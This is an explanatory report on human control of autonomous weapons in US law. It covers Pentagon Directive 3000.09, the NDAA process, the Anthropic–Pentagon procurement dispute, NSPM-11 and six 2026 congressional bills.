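# Human control and wider use of autonomous weapons in national legislation

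## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does human control of it mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once a person has activated it. Warships have carried guns of this kind for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and manufacturers are now building the same ability into drones, boats and ground vehicles. Some laws and bills require that people stay in charge of the use of force, some direct the armed forces to acquire more of these weapons, and a few do both. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a draft defence bill approved by a US Senate committee in June 2026 would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. What such laws and bills require in practice depends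 on the meaning of a few terms, many of which are disputed.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

American drafters mostly start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an internal policy that the department adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under that definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and engage them (use force against them) without further action by the operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), or ICRC, which promotes the law that protects people in war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words.

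Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on US weapons policy for members of Congress, explains that the Pentagon categorizes these weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A fairly simple gun can therefore qualify as an autonomous weapon, while a drone that uses machine learning extensively may not.

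The Phalanx is a gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Once the crew switch it on in automatic mode, its radar detects incoming objects, its computer identifies threats, and it fires without anyone choosing the particular target. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government paper for UN talks in Geneva, defends such systems on the ground that they hit incoming projectiles far faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

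The Switchblade 600, by contrast, is a small drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions that a person flew for most of the mission. The drone's guidance could keep following the target that the person had selected, even after the radio link failed. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous because it engages only targets that an operator has selected, however advanced its guidance is.

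Under the directive, the operator need not select each vehicle individually and may instead select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, is too broad. Just Security considers a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, the directive does not make clear whether a person or the software selected them.

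A weapon's category can also depend on how its users choose to operate it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But the operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The same drone could be autonomous by capability and semi-autonomous under standing orders. Legislators who attach duties to "autonomous weapons" have to decide whether capability or standing orders determine the category.

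### Where a person can exercise control

Soldiers and lawyers often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene after activation, the human is "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's primer matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The first match is inexact, because an operator who selects a group of tanks has not approved each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a finer scale of five levels, on which human control decreases as machine control increases.

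These terms all concern the final stage before a strike, but people can exercise control much earlier, beginning with design and testing. Engineers decide what the weapon will recognise as a target, how far it may travel and when it must stop. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further operator input. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and training for operators. Training matters because, according to the 2018 American paper, studies of accidents in which Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft often traced failures to operator error.

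The next decision is to activate the weapon in a given place for a given time. A commander might confine it to an enemy headquarters compound, where anything it hits is a lawful target, much as with artillery fire on the same ground. Or the weapon might react only to enemy radar signals. The commander chooses a setting and a type of target but, according to the ICRC, cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, because sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike. Circumstances can also change after activation. In an example from the American paper, the parties agree to a ceasefire after an attack is authorised but before it takes place. A strike on an authorised target would then count as an unintended engagement.

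The last opportunity for control is to approve or stop a single strike. This is often the weakest form of control because it depends on having time to decide. A missile closing on a ship leaves the crew seconds, and a large number of targets leaves operators little time for each one. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, recounts how Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each person whom the Lavender system had listed as a target. Lavender recommends targets and is not itself a weapon, but any operator with a queue of requests to approve faces the same problem. When operators have so little time, most of the control lies in how the engineers built the weapon and in when and where the commander switched it on.

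### Two rival standards

Governments have argued since the Geneva talks began in 2014 about how much of this control to require. Many states and most campaigners favour "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it broadly means that people understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and remain able to stop it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) tied it to identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them, and Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that states add a word such as "meaningful" or "effective" so that the control is not illusory. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding rule on meaningful human control or the similar "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

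The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon, and less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. The standard does not require a human in the loop. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2026), a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

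The American standard permits more because judgment at the moment of activation can be enough, whereas meaningful human control, on most readings, also requires some control over the weapon while it is operating. The Pentagon's wording sets no minimum level of judgment, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what level is appropriate, though certain new autonomous weapons need the approval of senior officials. The Lieber Institute's article presents the American standard as stricter, as if operators must always be able to intervene and override. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions off, and its principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it does not require anyone to watch the weapon while it operates, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes those with no supervising operator.

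The United States objects to the word "control". The 2018 paper argues that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends has full control but exercises almost no judgment. Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The button example shows that a person can have control while exercising little judgment, but it does not show that judgment is enough without control. A commander who realizes at noon that the morning's decision was wrong can act on that only if there is still a way to reach the weapon.

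American officials also object that no single threshold could fit every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal partly answers this objection with a set of "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine which of their five levels the law requires. Scharre (2017), a former Pentagon official who worked on the original directive, told the Geneva talks that the exact term mattered less than the question of which decisions in war need human judgment. That may hold for a diplomatic discussion, but engineers and military lawyers must apply the exact words of a statute. So far, drafters have left them considerable room for interpretation. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), nearly every military AI bill that senators introduced in May and June 2026 requires some form of human control, but none comprehensively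 defines "meaningful human control".

### What the law of armed conflict already requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon. The states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed in 2019 that this includes autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2025). The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules.

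Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use before they field it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy and told the Geneva talks that such legal reviews are essential to carrying out the law (United States, 2019).

The United States regards this body of law as a comprehensive framework. The ICRC (2026) accepts that it restricts autonomous weapons but says that it "does not provide all the answers", and wants a treaty that bans the most unacceptable types and regulates the rest. Both sides hold that people, not machines, must make the legal assessments, but their underlying disagreement is about when. The United States holds that a commander can make them in advance, by choosing an area and a type of target for which the answer is already clear.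 In a statement of March 2019, the ICRC held that combatants must keep the ability to make them "during the operation of the weapon system". The difference is slight for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea but large for a drone that searches a town for several hours, because a street that was empty at launch may have filled with people. The group of experts in Geneva leaned towards the ICRC's view in its 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes as stating that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law".

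### Control and responsibility

Control is what a person can do before or during an attack, while responsibility concerns who answers for it afterwards. Legislators often write as if one came with the other, but a law can easily require one without securing the other.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, states that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and the Constitution. This provision assigns responsibility without giving them a means of preventing violations. Another paragraph calls for AI that is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not specify who must have that ability or whether they must have it before a weapon fires.

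A bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026 would require the Pentagon to deploy AI and autonomy so that operators keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This duty of control does not by itself determine who is accountable if an operator has this means of intervention but fails to use it, or uses it too late.

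A commander who is responsible for a weapon but cannot control it may have to answer for a strike that nobody could have stopped, while an operator who has control but no responsibility has little reason to take care. A clear rule on responsibility does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Just Security's article on civilian protection points out that the law still places responsibility on people, including commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. But when civilians die because of a combination of poor data, a wrong output, a hurried operator and weak supervision, investigators may struggle to establish who was at fault.

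### How a US defence authorization act becomes law

In the United States, most attempts to write these standards into law are made through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorizes spending. Congress enacted an NDAA for 65 fiscal years in a row through fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the NDAA process. Few other bills are enacted so consistently, so senators with their own proposals on military AI try to add them to the NDAA.

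The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a bill. They hold hearings on the President's budget request, which usually arrives in February, and then amend and vote on their drafts in sessions called markups. The Senate committee generally holds its markups behind closed doors. Each bill can then go to its full chamber for further amendment and a vote.

The Constitution requires both chambers to pass exactly the same words, so members and staff of the two committees negotiate a single version, rarely in public. A formal conference committee usually did this work in the past, but negotiators now more often present their agreement as an amendment exchanged between the House and Senate. They can drop or greatly weaken a provision that one chamber adopted. A joint explanatory statement accompanies the negotiated text and, according to a companion primer from the Congressional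 Research Service, explains the elements of the agreement. The statement is not part of the law, but officials consult it to learn what Congress meant. Both chambers then vote on the text, though the Senate may first need the votes of 60 of its 100 members to end debate. If both chambers pass the bill, it goes to the President to sign or veto.

Even a signed NDAA provides no money. The act for fiscal year 2026 authorized $890.6 billion, but the Pentagon can spend only what Congress grants in separate appropriations laws, which follow similar steps, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills* explains. If the NDAA tells the armed forces to field more autonomous weapons, they therefore cannot buy them until Congress appropriates the money. A clause that forbids a use or requires a way to stop the weapon can bind as soon as the President signs the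 act, although the tests and training needed to put it into practice also require funding.

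## How did US law and policy treat military autonomy before the bills of 2026?

Before 2026, the main US rules on autonomous weapons came from the Pentagon. Its Directive 3000.09 set out how the armed forces should design, test and approve these weapons. No statute banned them or specified how much human control they needed. In the 2000s, Congress twice pushed the armed forces to replace crewed aircraft and vehicles with unmanned ones. From fiscal year 2024, it also demanded information about how the Pentagon applied the directive, but it left the directive's content to the Pentagon.

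### What the directive requires

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers to the target. It sets rules on human judgment, testing and training, and requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. The armed service that wants a weapon must also obtain a legal review. Such reviews predate the directive. The Pentagon has checked since 1974 whether its forces could lawfully use each new weapon, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

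The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but its glossary explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under the glossary, nobody has to achieve the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until such thresholds exist, the officials who approve a weapon have to judge what is acceptable.

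### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. It needs approval again before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, so even a prototype of an autonomous drone normally needs the second review before a service can use it in combat.

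The first review covers designs and plans. The three officials verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the service must have test evidence, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It must also have a way to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the weapon's use that could lead to failures.

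The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

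The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the second exemption. A gun that guarded the same ship but could select people as targets would need senior approval, even with an operator watching it. A drone that searched for enemy tanks by itself would also need approval, because it is an offensive weapon. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the exemptions without going through the review.

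Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends largely on how the service classifies it. The drone swarm that hunts for scattered tanks could fall on either side, because the directive leaves unclear whether the operator or the software selected those tanks. The services themselves submit weapons for review. They can ask an advisory group of Pentagon officials whether a weapon needs approval, but they do not have to. The directive does call for programmes to document why they consider a weapon exempt, so anyone in the department who later wants to challenge the decision has a record to consult.

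Software updates raise a similar problem, because an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces have good reason to retrain machine-learning models on new battlefield data, and that even small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing a new version can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next one. They propose keeping the full review but placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies, at each company's discretion, so that reviewers receive evidence throughout development and find fewer surprises at the end.

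The directive requires further tests after software changes but does not define "substantially". A programme could therefore retrain a weapon many times, treat each change as minor, and end up with a weapon quite unlike the one the senior officials approved.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver can last. A waiver lifts only the rules on senior review, so a service must still test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design it to allow human judgment. But the senior officials do not have to verify that the service has done so.

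### A policy that bans no weapon

The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon in advance, but reviewers can refuse a particular weapon, which then may not be developed or fielded. A weapon that selects human targets without human supervision could go into service if the senior officials found that it met the requirements. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service corrected "a number of news reports" on this point, stating that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

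The 2023 revision left that permissive approach in place. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, described it as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense (2023), and gained a set of ethical principles for AI, the flow chart and the advisory group, called the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took over a role in the review that the chairman had held under the earlier process (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed platforms and bases, and the revision also exempted those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The policy still did not cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of it, told reporters that other policies already governed them, according to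 DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch agreed that little of substance had changed, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The two assessments are compatible, because a clear procedure makes it harder for a programme to skip a check but also easier for a company or a service to find out how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

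Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the officials apply it, or whether they have ever refused a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming". Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

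The Pentagon's leaders can also replace the directive without a vote in Congress, as Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, did when she approved the 2023 version. They could weaken the rules without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", by adding an exemption, letting more junior officials give the approvals, or redefining "semi-autonomous" so that fewer weapons need the review. The Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions, published in July 2026 when the department was due to be revising them, argued for an update rather than an overhaul.

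### Statutes that promoted unmanned weapons

Long before the Pentagon wrote its directive, Congress at first wanted the armed forces to use more unmanned systems. Section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001 set a goal that one third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, would be unmanned by 2010, and one third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015.

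The act called for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" to take crews out of danger. An operator at a distance would presumably still decide when to fire. Remote control differs from letting a weapon select its own targets, but the two are connected because a remotely controlled vehicle needs a radio link. If an enemy jams that link, the vehicle must either stop fighting or carry on without its operator.

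The act for fiscal year 2007 went further. Section 941 required the Pentagon to adopt a policy that preferred unmanned systems in new acquisition programmes. Under the policy, developing a new crewed system would require a certification that an unmanned one could not meet the programme's needs. The section also required an assessment of progress towards the goals set in 2001.

The armed forces met neither goal. In 2006 the Pentagon ended the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, in which the Air Force and Navy were developing stealthy unmanned strike aircraft. In 2010 the long-range bombers and the F-15E strike fighter still carried crews. Predator and Reaper drones were attacking targets in Afghanistan by then, but they were too slow and too easy to shoot down to replace those aircraft against an enemy with modern air defences.

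In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which included armed robotic vehicles. In 2015 most of the Army's ground robots were small machines for finding and disarming bombs, and its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles had crews. Congress had set a numerical target and a deadline in law, but the technology was not ready and the services abandoned the programmes that might have produced it.

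### Statutes that added oversight

Congress then used three successive defence authorization acts to require the Pentagon to report on the directive itself, which the Pentagon could otherwise change and apply in private.

Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09, and to describe and explain the change. The committees can then object or write a different rule into the next year's bill, but the section gives them no power to delay a new directive.

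Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly "comprehensive report" through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report must also cover weapons that received a waiver, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The committees should therefore be able to learn what the Pentagon has refused to tell reporters.

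A year later Congress required faster notice of waivers. Under section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send an update if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and that older waivers might not appear in the yearly reports either. An emergency exception could therefore continue for years after a single notice to Congress.

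None of these three sections sets conditions that a weapon must meet. Their effect depends on what the committees do with the information. Having to explain a waiver to Congress in writing gives officials some reason to grant fewer, but they remain free to grant them.

Congress came closer to a substantive rule on nuclear weapons. Under section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025, it is US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that positive human action is required to carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of intent, which is weaker than the prohibition some members had sought. According to Liang, Senator Ed Markey and a bipartisan group in the House tried in 2023 to prohibit the use of autonomous systems to decide on a nuclear launch.

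By fiscal year 2026, Congress was promoting AI and asking for safeguards in the same act. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. Section 1534, for example, creates a task force to give staff isolated computing environments for trying out AI tools. Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI. By the end of January 2027, the committee must send Congress a strategy that covers both adoption and guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". Section 1513 requires new security standards for AI and directs the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of those standards against the harm of slowing development.

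Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The department has until June 2027 to write it and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. For example, a planning tool that helps a small staff choose targets could fall outside the definition.

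These sections deal with AI in general and do not set rules for the use of force. At the start of 2026, then, a weapon that selected its own targets still had to comply with the law of armed conflict and a Pentagon policy, and Congress was entitled to notice of changes and exceptions to that policy.

### The "any lawful use" order and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require companies that supply AI models to allow their deployment for "any lawful use". A strategy memo from the same day, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

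American law did not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rewrite its own directive, so a condition in a supplier's contract was one of the few restraints it could not change by itself. A contract term that allows "any lawful use" removes most of the restrictions that a supplier might add.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, set such conditions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon then broke down. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude. Officials feared the company might try to block some uses, and asked it to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to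 adapt its policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal on weapons by arguing that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." The immediate practical stakes may have been small, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether the Pentagon could use Claude that way. Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions and cited national security.

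On 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results have differed because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief that the appeals court in Washington was considering a designation under a general procurement law. A federal district court in California was considering a separate designation under a law specific to the Pentagon.

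The California court temporarily blocked the Pentagon designation challenged there on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The brief shows that the two orders concerned separate designations, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the refusal undid the California injunction. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that a dissatisfied department could stop buying the model, and that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures before making such a damaging designation.

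In August the California court ruled that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases concern procurement powers and free speech, so even a final judgment would not settle how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

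The dispute drew attention in Congress to how little of the policy on military autonomy was set by statute. Some members called for rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons. When the Senate committee's defence bill appeared in June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) attributed its limits on both disputed uses to the dispute. Liang attributes them more broadly to growing unease in the Senate about the administration's changes to military AI policy, starting with the January order.

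### The June memorandum and the rewrite of the directive

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year from then on. This gave Congress a reason to hurry, because the Pentagon might soon replace the policy that many of the senators wanted to build on. The memorandum probably did not prompt the senators' bills, however. Several were already public, Senators Coons and Reed introduced theirs only three days after the memorandum, and the Senate committee finished its draft two days after that.

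The brief instructions for the update require the new directive to take account of the rapid development of AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the policy in the rest of the memorandum. That policy calls for both rigorous testing and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The White House did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the standard of appropriate human judgment or the senior review.

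Other parts of the memorandum read like a response to the Anthropic dispute, although they do not name the company. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, subject to exceptions of up to a year. The government would then decide whether to use or stop a system, which makes its own rules for commanders and operators more important.

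Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that accidents could lead other countries to withdraw the use of bases or airspace, and that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an accident deliberately. These military objections apply even if an officer cares only about winning, because fielding a weapon quickly does not make up for friendly fire or the loss of an air base.

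The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. There appears to be no public report of a new directive as of early December, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the existing senior review as current. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because section 251 requires it to notify the defence committees of a change but not the public.

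## What do the separate US bills of 2026 require of people?

Between March and July 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills that would put the human role in autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could not change it just by revising Directive 3000.09. None would stop the armed forces from using AI in weapons. The bills differ in which systems they cover, whether a person has to watch a weapon or approve its targets, and who must be satisfied before a service can field it.

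### Sponsors and status

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March, less than three weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Four more Senate bills followed in early June, just before the Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. On 8 June, Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, or RAIDA Act. The House bill, the *Human Authority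 over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, followed on 16 July.

All six senators are Democrats, and none of their bills had a Republican co-sponsor at introduction. The House bill has a Republican sponsor, Tom Barrett of Michigan, alongside the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

Some of the Senate proposals had more Republican support than their lists of sponsors show. In *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her legislation to enter the base text of the defence bill, which she saw as a sign of bipartisan agreement. According to Liang, the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and includes substantial portions of a text by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

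None of the six appears to have got past its chamber's armed services committee as a separate bill. In late August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the March referral to committee as the latest action on Slotkin's bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The duties side by side

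The table leaves out exemptions and waivers, which narrow several of these duties. It also gives only a short version of the bans on domestic surveillance, most of which have little to do with weapons.

| Bill | Systems covered | What people must be able to do | Who approves | Testing before fielding | Records | Outright bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | AI in autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and domestic monitoring | Exercise appropriate judgment and supervision over lethal force | No new approver | Nothing new, except under a waiver | Notices of waivers | AI to launch nuclear weapons; monitoring in the US without an individual legal basis; lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision |
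| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | "High-consequence" AI, including targeting aids and autonomous weapons | Understand outputs; pause, override or shut down; escalate anomalies | An under secretary or the vice chairman; Congress for most offensive autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, against an adversary where feasible | Logs for audits and investigations | AI to pick nuclear targets or launch; much profiling of Americans at home; most offensive autonomous weapons, unless Congress approves |
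| Kelly, S. 4682 | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Understand the context; supervise, intervene or terminate; ensure legality | Operational test office, for weapons that can work unsupervised | Reliability tests and simulated enemy interference | Targeting data, decision logic, operator actions; incident repository | None |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI | Set limits, analyse outputs, shut down; one commander has ultimate control | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, twice | Realistic tests that include civilians | As in Kelly's bill, plus the accountable commander | Removing people from nuclear decisions; several kinds of surveillance and profiling |
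| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Monitor consistently; detect unintended behaviour; disengage | Under secretary for research and engineering, twice | Realistic tests under the operational test office | System data after initial tests; yearly report to Congress | AI to decide on a nuclear launch; much monitoring without a warrant; lethal force without appropriate judgment |
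| Beyer and others, H.R. 9729 | Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems | Oversee or approve lethal use; check targets for five years | Nobody specified | None | Names of responsible people; one report to Congress | None |

### Weapons, or everything that helps to choose a target

The AI that has drawn the most attention in recent US operations helps people find targets but does not fire weapons. Just Security's article on civilian protection cites a sworn statement about the 2026 war with Iran by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The officer said a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software platform. The officer also described strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. A bill that regulated only autonomous weapons would not cover software like Maven.

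Gillibrand's bill most clearly covers AI targeting software. It requires senior approval for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting by programs that combine intelligence or recommend targets. The House bill applies to any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system, so it would probably cover a strike by a piloted aircraft on a target that Maven had suggested. The duties in Kelly's bill and the RAIDA Act extend to any "artificial intelligence capability", a term that neither defines. However, the RAIDA Act exempts systems that are not weapons, which may exclude much of this software.

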